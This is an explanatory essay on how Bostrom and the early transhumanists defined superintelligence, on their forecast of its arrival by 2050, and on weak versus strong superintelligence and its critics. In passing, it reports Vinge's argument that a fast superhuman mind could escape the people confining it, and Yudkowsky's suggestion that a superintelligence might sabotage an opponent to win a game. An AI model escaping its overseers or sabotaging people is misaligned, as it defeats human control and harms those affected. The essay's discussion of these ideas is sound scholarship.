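# Superintelligence as early transhumanists defined it, and their expectation that it would arrive by 2050

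## The transhumanists and the documents that defined superintelligence

In the late 1990s, transhumanist writers settled on a definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. It could be a computer, a network of computers, or a human brain with extra circuitry. Many transhumanists expected the first one to exist before 2050. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in three texts he wrote between 1997 and 2003, two of which also record the expectation. His phrase "practically every field" leaves room for exceptions, so "superior in every way", as people often shorten the definition, overstates his claim.

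### The movement

Transhumanists regard the current human species as an early phase of its development, and they want people to be free to use technology to develop it further. Version 2.1 of the *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) gives this view a formal definition in two parts. The first describes a movement whose members think it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition, chiefly by ending ageing and enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological abilities. The second describes a field that studies the consequences and risks of such technologies and the ethics of using them. Neither part mentions artificial intelligence or sets a date, so someone could accept the whole definition and still believe that superintelligence is a fantasy.

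The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. Bostrom traced it to a 1957 book by the biologist Julian Huxley, but added that Huxley's meaning was slightly different from today's. The modern meaning comes from the philosopher Max More. His 1990 definition, which appears near the top of Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, describes a class of life philosophies whose followers seek to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. Jeffrey (2025), a doctoral thesis written from outside the movement, describes transhumanism as a philosophical worldview that became a cultural movement.

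More was also the first to organise it. He and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy", an informal opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to grow. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, told subscribers that the institute wanted to use technology to extend life, augment intelligence, move people off the planet and develop artificial intelligence, among other goals. The magazine covered smart drugs, molecular computers and how to abolish income tax. Marvin Minsky, the artificial intelligence researcher from MIT, was the keynote speaker at the institute's 1995 conference in Santa Monica. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, classes the Extropians' politics as anarcho-capitalist, meaning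 that they hoped markets would replace the state.

Early transhumanists did much of their thinking by email. The extropians mailing list started in 1991, a year before the Extropy Institute. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the total at about 256,000 messages over 20 years, or roughly 35 a day.

In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded a second organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, for transhumanists of all political views. They also wanted academics to take the subject seriously, and from 1999 the association published a peer-reviewed journal. Hughes describes the association as more academic and politically inclusive than the Extropians, and less inclined to expect a sudden, total break with the existing order. He was an insider, having been the association's secretary for a time, but the Extropy Institute's own advertising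 tends to support his description. The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2009, and the dwindling Extropians eventually merged into it.

### Three texts by one author

The oldest of the three is Bostrom's paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He opened with the definition, then asked how much computing power a human brain has, when computers would match it, where the software would come from, and how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a superintelligence. He finished a first version in 1997, published the paper in the *International Journal of Futures Studies* in 1998, and revised it that October. He later updated the online copy with four postscripts, the last in March 2008. Much of what he added concerned new supercomputers.

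Two terms from the paper recur in this subject. *Ops* are computing operations per second, the unit Bostrom used to compare brains with machines. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 reached 1.5 trillion ops. (In the FAQ he switched to "instructions per second" for the same purpose.) *Human-level AI* is a machine that matches ordinary human ability across intellectual tasks generally. Bostrom didn't define the phrase, and other authors have since set different thresholds for it, so a date for human-level AI means little unless one knows which threshold it refers to.

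In the abstract, Bostrom promised to outline the case for believing that superhuman artificial intelligence would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033. He explained in the 2008 postscript that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because one could also outline a case against, and that all things considered he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. The 2033 date is also about 17 years earlier than the one he later attributed to transhumanists in general.

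*FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998) is an email that answers "What is superintelligence?" in nine paragraphs. Bostrom posted it to the extropians list on 5 August 1998 from the London School of Economics, as a draft entry for a list of frequently asked questions about transhumanism. He repeated the paper's definition with small changes and condensed its argument about hardware and software into a couple of paragraphs. He also added what transhumanists believed about when superintelligence would arrive and what they wanted for themselves, neither of which is in the paper.

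The draft grew into the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which first came out in 1999. Version 2.1, which the World Transhumanist Association published in October 2003, has 56 pages, about two of them on superintelligence. The other topics range from stem cells to whether living forever in a perfect world would be boring.

Bostrom intended the FAQ as a broad consensus statement of "responsible transhumanism", for both newcomers and experienced transhumanists who wanted a reference. By his count, close to a hundred people contributed in some way. Anders Sandberg, then a doctoral student in neuroscience, supplied the material behind several of the original sections. Kathryn Aegis and the artist Natasha Vita-More wrote large parts of the first version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, helped edit the second version. Bostrom published the FAQ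 under his own name and took responsibility for any remaining errors.

Humanity+ gives a slightly different account, which names six people first, including More, Vita-More and Bostrom, and then lists dozens of other contributors. It also credits the Extropy Institute as a source for the first version and says the World Transhumanist Association adopted the document only in 2001. The two accounts include nearly all the same people and differ mainly in whom they name first. This difference hardly matters for the entry on superintelligence, because most of the 2003 entry already appears in the email Bostrom signed in 1998.

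Bostrom wrote all three texts, and in the FAQ he cited his own paper as further reading. Much the same people commented on them. Of the five whom he thanked by name in the paper, three (Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson and Peter McCluskey) were also among the contributors to the FAQ. Because the texts are not independent, their agreement shows that Bostrom was consistent but is weak evidence of how many other people agreed with him.

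### "Many but not all"

In the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that "many but not all transhumanists" expected someone to create superintelligence within the first half of the century. The 1998 email was slightly more cautious, with "many (but by no means all)". In another FAQ answer, on whether such developments might take thousands of years, Bostrom wrote that the vast majority of transhumanists expected superintelligence in less than a hundred years, or by about 2100, and that many expected it well within the first third of the century, or by the early 2030s. He gave no numbers, so we can't tell how many fewer transhumanists expected it by the early 2030s than by 2050.

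These are Bostrom's impressions of opinion in his own movement, which he was well placed to judge. He chaired the association and had spent years on the mailing lists, and dozens of the people he was describing read the FAQ in draft, so a badly wrong sentence would probably have drawn complaints. But people who comment on drafts and write to mailing lists are the keen ones. *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank from the same circles, reported that fewer than one in ten respondents to a poll of the institute's readers thought uploading "bound to happen". It remarked that anyone who followed the popular blogs and lists might have supposed that everybody was convinced. The poll was still open, and "bound to happen" is a strong claim, but the warning about mailing lists applies directly to the FAQ.

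Real surveys of the membership came later. Reynolds (2008) criticized the association's third member survey in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a hostile comment that highlighted one finding: almost a third of respondents expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic" social change worldwide by 2040. Reynolds took "cataclysmic" to mean disastrous and wondered why such people would promote the technologies. Hughes, citing a 2008 Humanity+ publication, wrote that only a minority of transhumanists believed in a singularity by 2050.

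The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used *Singularity* to mean the break in history that he expected greater-than-human intelligence to cause. Someone can expect superintelligence by 2050 without expecting such a break, so neither figure contradicts the FAQ, but both are reasons not to read Bostrom's "many" as "most".

Transhumanists did not all share this expectation. Bostrom insisted that transhumanism was "not a fixed set of dogmas" and described a family of worldviews whose holders disagreed on many issues. Of the seven currents he listed, only singularitarianism took the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence as its main concern, while others centred on the abolition of suffering, on democratic politics or on art. He also noted that transhumanists differed widely in how probable they thought Vinge's singularity was. A survey that Hughes (2013) described in *Transhumanism,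 Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* still found a split. Almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, and a quarter supported transhumanism alone, so about a third of the transhumanists surveyed did not support singularitarianism.

### What they hoped to get from it

Superintelligence mattered to transhumanists, even to some who doubted the predicted date, because it could achieve their other goals for them. If a machine could do research better than people, it could work out how to stop ageing or repair a frozen brain. In the 1998 email Bostrom wrote that superintelligence "is the last invention that humans will ever need to make", an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. By 2003 the claim was only that superintelligence "may be" the last invention.

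In both versions of the entry, Bostrom wrote that making sure superintelligence helped people and did not harm them was perhaps the most important task humanity would ever face. Elsewhere in the FAQ, he warned that a carelessly designed superintelligence, with goals that took no account of human welfare, could cause human extinction.

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that transhumanists also "tend to want to grow into and become superintelligences themselves". He again softened the claim for the FAQ, where he wrote that "many" would like to and that the goal is "obviously" long-term and uncertain. The wish was fairly common among the leaders. In a 1999 speech that critics reproduced in CGS's *Advocates for transhuman*, More looked forward to raising people's physical and intellectual abilities "beyond those of any human in history". The general word for what they hoped to become was "posthuman", a being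 whose basic capacities exceed those of present people so far that it is no longer clearly human. Both a machine and a person who had changed enough could count as posthuman.

The date of superintelligence mattered personally to readers who hoped to become posthuman. Bostrom told readers of the FAQ that nobody could become posthuman yet, but that those who lived long enough to see the technologies arrive might get the chance. He advised them to live healthily, avoid smoking, save some money for future treatments, and sign up for cryonics, the storage of legally dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. A reader who was 30 in 2003 would be 77 in 2050, and so could hope to live to see superintelligence if it came by mid-century, but would need cryonics to benefit if it came in 2100. This personal interest is a reason to examine the argument for the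 forecast closely, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

Bostrom described two routes by which a person might get there. One was gradual augmentation of the living brain with drugs that sharpen thinking, mental techniques, wearable computers and, later, implants and direct links between nerves and chips. The other was uploading. An *upload* is a human mind that has been copied from its brain and runs on a computer. Making one might involve scanning the brain's connections in fine detail, perhaps slice by slice under an electron microscope, and then carrying out the same computations in a machine. Bostrom reckoned that an upload on a computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain would think a thousand times as fast, so the outside world would seem to have slowed down by the same factor. An upload would also be easier to enhance further than a biological brain.

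According to Bostrom, many transhumanists said their willingness to upload would depend on what life as an upload was like and what the alternatives were, and some doubted that uploading would ever be possible. Philosophers disagreed about when the copy would be the same person as the original, especially if the scan destroyed the brain or somebody made several copies.

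## What the definition says, clause by clause

Bostrom reworded his definition almost every time he gave it. I. J. Good had written a similar one three decades earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965). Good argued that human survival depended on the early construction of an *ultraintelligent machine*, which he defined as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" people engage in.

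In version 1.1 of his paper, Bostrom (1997) wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He changed the verb in the 1998 email and again in the 2003 FAQ, then reworded nearly all of it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a sceptical lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) quoted a second wording from that book, one that Bostrom conceded was vague.

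| Text | How much better | Better than whom | In which fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965 | "can far surpass" | "any man however clever" | "all the intellectual activities" |
| Bostrom, 1997 paper | "much smarter than" | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" |
| Bostrom, 1998 email | "greatly outperforms" | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" |
| Bostrom, 2003 FAQ | "has the capacity to radically outperform" | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" |
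| Bostrom, 2014 book | "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of" | "humans" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Bostrom, 2014 book, second wording | "greatly outperform" | "the best current human minds" | "many very general cognitive domains" |

The biggest change is from Good's "all" to Bostrom's "practically every". Good needed "all" for his argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual activities must also surpass them at designing machines, and could build a better one. This conclusion doesn't follow from "practically every field", because machine design could be one of the exceptions. Bostrom partly addressed this problem by naming scientific creativity as one of the fields.

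His changes of verb matter less. "Smarter" describes what a mind is like, "outperforms" describes what it does, and "capacity" describes what it could do, even if it never has. In 2014 he again defined superintelligence by performance. He also dropped "best" from the main wording, so, read literally, a superintelligence need only be far ahead of people in general. The second wording restores "best" and adds "current", so the standard doesn't rise if people later enhance their brains. But "many" domains is a much weaker demand than "practically every" field, since a mind could be far ahead in many domains and behind in many others.

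### An intellect

Bostrom never defined "intellect", but he made clear that it could be almost any kind of thinking thing. His 1997 list included computers, networks of computers and cultured brain tissue. In the 1998 email he added that the software could be classical AI, a neural network or a mixture of the two. He also left open whether the mind would be faster than a human one or better in kind, which is the difference between weak and strong superintelligence.

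The December 1997 version has nothing about consciousness. By August 1998 Bostrom had added that a superintelligence might or might not be conscious and have subjective experiences, so people who think no machine could ever be conscious can still believe in superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* uses the same point against the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that certain kinds of machine cannot have minds. Even if they are right, a machine might still solve problems better than people do. The definition may not be entirely neutral about consciousness, though, because it requires "general wisdom". Someone who thinks wisdom depends on having had feelings would have to conclude that an unconscious superintelligence is impossible.

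In the revised paper, Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. He acknowledged that they can do things no individual can, but said that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single human brain. His example was that you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

A company can hand any task, including conversation or chess, to its best employee, but it then performs only as well as that employee. It can therefore outdo the best human only in work that many people can share. Companies are also slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group post on one chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than anyone else could. Any extra intelligence the company applies to theft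 went into its procedures, perhaps months or years earlier.

The claim that companies are not intellects is harder to defend. Bostrom accepted a network of computers as a possible intellect, so having many parts can't disqualify a company. Good (1962) had already noticed the difficulty in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought machines would communicate with one another and act as a single machine, whereas human committees have to rely on "the slow medium of speech". If the communication were tight enough, he wrote, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. If Good was right, a company differs from a network of computers only in degree, and Bostrom's case for excluding companies has to rest mainly on his other reason, their poor performance.

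By 2014 Bostrom had included groups. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, cites his book in defining a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Today's scientific community still doesn't qualify, but now because it is itself one of the current systems that a collective superintelligence would have to outstrip.

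### Much smarter

MIRI adopted Bostrom's definition as a working one but warned that "much" and "practically" are vague. "Much" at least rules out a narrow win. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky calls a machine "weakly superhuman" in a field if it beats all people most of the time and most people all of the time, and "strongly superhuman" if it is better than everybody by a significant margin. A program that wins six games out of ten against the world champion is weakly superhuman, while Bostrom's "much" implies something closer to strongly superhuman.

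In some fields, no mind, however intelligent, can be much better than a human. A child can learn to play tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) without mistakes, and two players who make no mistakes always draw. If tic-tac-toe counts as an intellectual activity, then Good's definition, taken literally, describes a machine that cannot exist.

Bostrom's "practically" allows exceptions for games like tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence cannot play better than a competent human. Yudkowsky instead required a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, where "optimal" means that nothing could do better. He added that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent, and sabotage is a different field with plenty of room for superhuman skill.

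### Practically every field

It helps to write the definition as a test. Take a list of n fields. In each field, let h be the score of the best human and s the score of the mind in question. Let m be the margin that counts as "much", and let e be the share of fields in which the mind may fall short, to stand for "practically". The mind is a superintelligence if

(number of fields in which s ≥ h + m) ÷ n ≥ 1 − e.

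In fields like tic-tac-toe, a perfect score can also count as a pass. Good's definition says "all", which allows no exceptions, so e is zero. Bostrom didn't specify the fields, how to score them, the margin or the share of exceptions, so the test shows the form of his definition but can't by itself determine whether a system is superintelligent. It also leaves open whether anyone could score something like general wisdom.

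Suppose, using invented numbers, that minds can be scored in ten fields: mathematics, scientific creativity, programming, medicine, law, planning, writing, music, general wisdom and social skills. The best human scores 100 in each. If "much" means 20 points higher, a mind needs at least 120 to pass in a field. If "practically every" permits one exception in ten, it must pass in at least nine. For comparison, a mind is "better on average" if its mean score is at least 120.

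| Mind | Scores | Every field | Practically every field | Better on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 125 in all ten | Yes | Yes | Yes (125) |
| B | 130 in nine, 90 in music | No | Yes | Yes (126) |
| C | 200 in the first five, 60 in the last five | No | No | Yes (130) |
| D | 125 in nine, 20 in music | No | Yes | No (114.5) |

Only A passes in every field. A, B and D pass in practically every field, which is Bostrom's standard, and A, B and C are better on average. C has the highest average of the four even though it is well below the best humans in half the fields, including wisdom and social skills. D matches A in every field except music, but its music score is so low that it fails on average. Because Bostrom's standard would exclude C and accept D, "better on average" is not simply a looser version of it.

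Mind A also has *dominance* over the best humans, meaning it is better than they are in every field compared, so it scores higher however the fields are weighted. For the others, the result depends on the weights. If music counts for more than 75% of the total, B's weighted score falls below the best humans' 100, though hardly anyone would weight music that heavily. C falls behind more easily, because its five weak fields already make up 50% of an evenly weighted total and it scores below the humans once they make up more than about 71%. A person who cares mostly about wisdom, social skills and the arts could reasonably prefer the humans to C.

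The result also depends on how finely one divides the fields. If music counts as three fields (composing, performing and criticism) and B scores 90 in each, B has three exceptions in twelve fields, or 25%. B then fails, although nothing about it has changed. Anyone applying the definition seriously has to settle on a list of fields first.

In 2014 Bostrom narrowed the list of fields by adding "of interest", making the wording "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually", like the earlier "practically", allows almost any field to be an exception, as long as there are few. "Of interest" allows any number of exceptions, but only in fields nobody cares about. The definition doesn't specify whose interest counts, and a composer and a chemist would list different fields.

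The early wordings also name three fields: scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom introduced them with "including", which most naturally means that a superintelligence must excel in all three, even if it falls short in others. If B's one weak field were social skills instead of music, B would still have only one exception in ten, but it would fail the definition as Bostrom phrased it.

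He didn't explain why he chose these three fields, but computers were weak in them. In 1965 Good had credited machines with speed and accuracy in routine calculation and people with imagination, which is close to scientific creativity. Requiring social skills rules out a mind that can only do science. MIRI similarly wrote that greater-than-human intelligence includes the ability to manipulate the social environment as well as to do science and play chess. The 2014 wording omits the three fields.

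### The best human brains

The example gave the best human 100 in every field, but the person who scores 100 in mathematics is presumably not the one who scores 100 in music. "The best human brains" could mean the best specialist in each field, or outstanding individuals, each compared with the mind separately.

Under Good's definition the two readings are equivalent, because a machine that beats every person at every activity also beats the best specialist at each, and the reverse is also true. Once a definition allows exceptions, the readings can disagree completely. Suppose ten specialists each score 100 in a different field and 40 in the other nine, and a machine scores 90 in all ten. The machine beats each specialist by 50 points in nine fields and loses only in that specialist's own field. If the definition permits one exception in ten, the machine is far ahead of each of them when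 compared one at a time. On the specialist reading it fails in all ten fields, because the best specialist in each scores higher.

Bostrom probably meant the specialists. "Brains" is plural, and "the best human brains in practically every field" is most easily read as the best brains in each field. Yudkowsky's scale also compares a machine with all humans within one domain, and therefore with the best of them. On this reading, a machine that was a very good doctor, lawyer, novelist and physicist at once would be unlike any person who has ever lived, but it would not be a superintelligence until it was much better than the best specialists in practically every field.

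Yudkowsky went further, writing that a superintelligence's estimates should almost always be so good that no person or human group could predict which way they would be wrong. Bostrom's early wordings compare a superintelligence only with brains, so a machine that fit them could be much better than every individual physicist and still learn something from a large collaboration of physicists.

### Chess programs, untrained minds and single weaknesses

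A chess program does not meet the definition. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the year Bostrom wrote his paper, and calculators had surpassed people at arithmetic long before that. As Wilks pointed out, this is why the definition needs many domains. In the ten-field example, a program that was superhuman in one field and useless in the others would qualify only if the definition allowed nine exceptions.

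A collection of such programs is harder to classify. Suppose engineers wrote a superhuman program for each of the ten fields and a switchboard that sent every question to the right program. The collection would get excellent scores, and Bostrom accepted networks of computers, so it might pass. But it could do nothing with a problem outside the ten fields. MIRI considers the ability to adapt to radically new problems central to human intelligence, and it measures a machine by how well it achieves its goals across a wide range of environments. The test could cover this ability by adding fields that the engineers didn't know about in advance. Otherwise, the collection can be excluded only if it isn't an "intellect", and Bostrom didn't define that word precisely enough to settle whether it is.

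A system that could excel at nearly everything, but that nobody has trained yet, may well be a superintelligence by the 2003 wording because it has the capacity to outperform people, though it isn't one by the 1998 wording because it doesn't yet outperform anyone. Good drew a similar distinction in 1962, when he wrote of building a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a baby, and then with that of "the baby Newton and better". People would still have to educate the machine before it could do any science.

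The 2003 wording has the advantage of covering a superintelligence that has never written poetry or is not allowed to practise medicine. But "capacity" needs a limit. A large enough computer with no software has that capacity in the sense that the right program would let it outperform everyone, yet few people would call it a superintelligence.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's book distinguishes between a mind's "direct reach", which covers what it can do itself, and its "indirect reach", which also includes what it could do by first creating some other kind of mind. If indirect reach counted as capacity, human beings might already qualify as superintelligent, since they may one day build a superintelligence. So "capacity" in the FAQ is best taken to mean what a mind could do after ordinary learning, without anyone redesigning it.

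A mind that surpasses humans in every field but one would not be an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense, but Bostrom would count it as a superintelligence in most cases. In a bracketed note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, an editor of the volume wrote that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they could get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. His main example was psychical research, the study of telepathy and similar phenomena. Hardly anyone would refuse to call a machine superintelligent because it was bad at psychical research. A weakness in designing machines would be far more serious, because such a mind could meet Bostrom's definition and still be unable to start the chain of improvements that Good expected.

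### Why "superior in every way" is a stronger claim

People who shorten the definition to "superior in every way" drop "practically", so they allow no exceptions and would reject B and D in the ten-field example. They also replace "field" with the much broader "way", which includes being taller, kinder or better-looking. None of these is a field in which one intellect can be smarter than another. The popular phrase is weaker in one respect, because it omits "much". A mind slightly better than the best humans at everything would be superior in every way, but it would not be a superintelligence.

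Some writers have also moved back towards Good's "all". Yudkowsky requires superhuman or optimal performance across all cognitive domains, and another EA Forum entry, last edited in 2022, refers to "all relevant domains" and "any human". The word "relevant" leaves room for exceptions, and both definitions are about intellectual performance. Neither requires perfection, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligence to know everything or be able to bring about every outcome. For example, it might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but no human should be able to tell that its estimate was 10% too low.

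Physical skill mostly falls outside the definition. Bostrom compared brains, and in 2014 he wrote of "cognitive performance", so a superintelligence need not be strong or agile. Surgery and tennis are harder to classify because both also depend heavily on the brain. An upload without a body might understand surgery better than any surgeon but be unable to hold a scalpel. Counting the surgeon's judgment but not the manual skill fits the wording, though Bostrom didn't discuss the matter. If he had meant to include sport, dance and every craft, a mind without a body might fall short in too many fields to qualify.

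Taste is more likely to count, at least where people can agree that some work is better than other work. A preference for one flavour of ice cream over another is not a skill, and nobody can be much better at it than anyone else. Good treated taste as something a machine could lack. He bet against a ceiling to machine intelligence but admitted there might be one. If there was, he expected machines to write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired "by gifted human standards".

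Moral judgment probably belongs under "general wisdom", since a mind much wiser than the best human brains ought to be good at seeing what is at stake in a decision and whom it would hurt. But the definition covers only knowing what is right, not wanting to do it. A machine that understood ethics better than any philosopher but did not care about it would still satisfy Bostrom's definition. His warnings about a carelessly designed superintelligence depend on this difference, because there would be much less to worry about if superintelligence also meant moral superiority.

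## Faster thinking and better thinking

A mind could outdo the best human brains by thinking faster or by thinking better, and Bostrom named both possibilities in the FAQ. *Weak superintelligence* is a human intellect run at a higher speed, for instance as an upload on a fast computer. *Strong superintelligence* is faster than a human brain and also "smarter in a qualitative sense".

A decade earlier, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) had made nearly the same distinction between "weak superhumanity" and "strong superhumanity". The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely use its results. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Given years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out, so speed alone would be enough to escape.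 But he thought too many writers had the weak kind in mind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

### A thousand times faster

The FAQ's thousandfold upload gets a thousand days of thought out of every calendar day, or about 2.7 years.

| Time outside | Time for the upload |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

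Work that consists almost entirely of thinking, such as proving a theorem or plotting a novel, would speed up by the full factor. Most other work would speed up less because it involves waiting. A three-month drug trial would still take three months, which the upload would experience as 250 years. If a colleague took a minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like nearly 17 hours. A program that runs for an hour on an ordinary computer would seem to take almost six weeks.

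If a project takes a person T years, a share f of that time is thinking, and the upload thinks k times as fast, then the upload needs

T × (f ÷ k + 1 − f) years.

If a ten-year project is half thinking and half waiting, an upload running at a thousand times human speed would finish the thinking in less than two days, but the waiting would still take five years, so the project would go only twice as fast. If 90% of the project is thinking, the upload would need about a year. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much they gain by speeding up one part of a system. A fast thinker could reduce the waiting by designing better experiments or running many at once, but thinking faster wouldn't make cells divide faster.

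Vinge also doubted that a mind that was only fast would last. He guessed that his weakly superhuman prisoner would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", and wrote that any mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At the FAQ's speed, a few thousand years of thought take only a few calendar years. Nobody has lived long enough to test this guess, but it is a reason not to assume that a thousand years of thought are worth a thousand times as much as one year.

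### The dog's brain

Bostrom argued for strong superintelligence by analogy with a dog. He wrote that speeding up a dog's brain, by any amount, would not produce the equivalent of a human intellect, and that there might likewise be kinds of smartness that even a very fast human brain could not reach. Vinge had used the same example in 1993, when he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. In an older passage that *Vinge law* reproduces, Vinge wrote that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could.

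The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dog's brain would not produce a human intellect at any speed.
2. So people differ from dogs in more than speed.
3. Some possible minds stand to people as people stand to dogs.
4. So some possible minds are beyond people at any speed.

The first premise is hard to doubt, and the second follows from it. The argument depends almost entirely on the third, and the example of the dog doesn't support it, because a gap below us leaves open whether there is another above us. Minds might come in many levels, in which case it would be odd if people happened to be at the highest. Or there might be a single threshold, as there is with reading. A slow reader can get through the same books as a fast one, while someone who can't read gets through none. If people have crossed a threshold of that kind and dogs haven't, there may not be a second one.

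Bostrom claimed only that such minds "might" exist. He suggested that larger or better-connected networks of neurons could provide some of the missing abilities, while others might need a reorganised brain or new layers on top of the old ones. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a reason to think that human brains are not the best possible. Neurons need a lot of energy, and he argued that our brains stopped growing when the benefit of more neurons no longer justified the extra food. If he was right, food limited the size of our brains more than any limit on thought did. Better brains are therefore likely, though they would not necessarily be better in kind.

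Nobody can give an example of an idea that people could never understand. We can list things that dogs will never understand, such as calculus, because we understand them ourselves. If some ideas were permanently beyond people, nobody could list them, so the lack of examples is weak evidence for or against their existence.

Yudkowsky's essay also does not fully separate speed from quality. He thought that adding neurons to a mental ability would make it faster, widen its search, and let it perceive finer detail. His example was a machine that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter, which puts it ahead of six billion people who know a trillion words between them but have never noticed letters. He also pointed to the chess computer Deep Thought, whose makers got qualitatively better play by applying enough brute-force computation to a simple search. A faster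 computer can therefore produce better thinking if the program uses the extra power to consider more possibilities, instead of just reaching the same thoughts sooner. He admitted that his claim about neurons would be hard to prove without further experiments.

### The human with scrap paper

After the dog example, Bostrom objected that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence "may not be clear-cut". A human who lived long enough, made no mistakes and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute any function that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to fixed rules, and a person with a pencil can follow the same rules. Bostrom added Church's thesis, which he took to mean that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system can. (Logicians usually use the name for a narrower claim,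 about what a person can calculate by following rules.) If a strong superintelligence is a physical system, the patient human could therefore work out every answer it would give.

One reply is that the human would take far too long. A human brain carries out between 10^14 and 10^17 instructions per second, by the FAQ's estimates. Someone working on paper at one instruction per second would need about 3 million years to reproduce a single second of brain activity on the lower estimate, and about 3 billion on the higher. Thinking a thousand times as fast would cut the lower figure to about 3,000 years. These figures are for a human brain, which a superintelligence would presumably exceed.

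Another reply is that computing an answer is different from understanding it. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. The human with the scrap paper would likewise end up with the superintelligence's answer and might have no idea why it was right. If anything understood the answer, it would be the whole system of man, rules and paper, in which the man does the job of a processor. He would also need somebody to give him the rules for a superintelligence, which unaided people might be unable to find.

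I think these replies preserve the distinction for all practical purposes, but the objection still weakens the dog argument. A dog could not follow the rules however long it lived, but people can run any program, if slowly, which is some evidence that they have crossed a threshold. Damien Sullivan, quoted in Hanson's *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), made a similar point on the extropians list. He could believe in minds too fast to follow, or in one mind that combined Einstein, Bach and Darwin. But he thought it incoherent to rely on the Church–Turing thesis to build a mind on a computer and then expect that mind to do more than a computer can. This is a good objection to minds that exceed the limits of computation, but a strong superintelligence needs only a better program than ours.

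### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch made the threshold into a general theory in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. He thinks universality arrives in a jump. A simple calculating machine can do only the sums its makers built into it, while a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. In the same way, Deutsch argues, an animal has a fixed repertoire, while a mind that can invent and criticise explanations has no limit on what it can explain. Such minds can differ in speed and memory, but people can make up for a lack of either with computers and other tools. He thinks the idea that other minds could understand a truth people never could is little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

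If Deutsch is right, the third premise of the dog argument is false. Weak superintelligence would still be possible, but strong superintelligence would not, at least if "better in kind" means having thoughts we could never understand.

Deutsch's critics can answer that mathematicians have proved the universality of computers, but that nobody has proved anything similar about explanation. Deutsch relies on the impressive record of what people have explained, including stars and atoms, which their ancestors did not need to understand to survive. But something we could never explain would look to us like any of our many unsolved problems.

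I think a better answer is to grant him universality but point out that it implies little about performance. Two chess programs can run on identical universal computers, with the same time to think, and one can still win every game. Similarly, two universal explainers could be able to understand all the same things eventually, while one hits on the right idea far more often. A person can follow a proof he would never have found. Bostrom's definition is about how well a mind performs in each field, so a superintelligence needs only to be much better at finding such proofs.

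Treating memory as a minor difference is also a problem. If an explanation has more parts than anyone can keep in mind, a notebook may not be enough to make it clear, and understanding it may require a larger working memory. Someone who changed their brain that much would be on the way to becoming a strong superintelligence. Deutsch doesn't object to people improving themselves, so the disagreement here is partly about whether to call the result a person with better equipment or a new kind of mind.

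### Goldfish and insects

The transhumanists debated much the same question in 1998. Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people, and had called the world after the singularity "unknowable". In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on the extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

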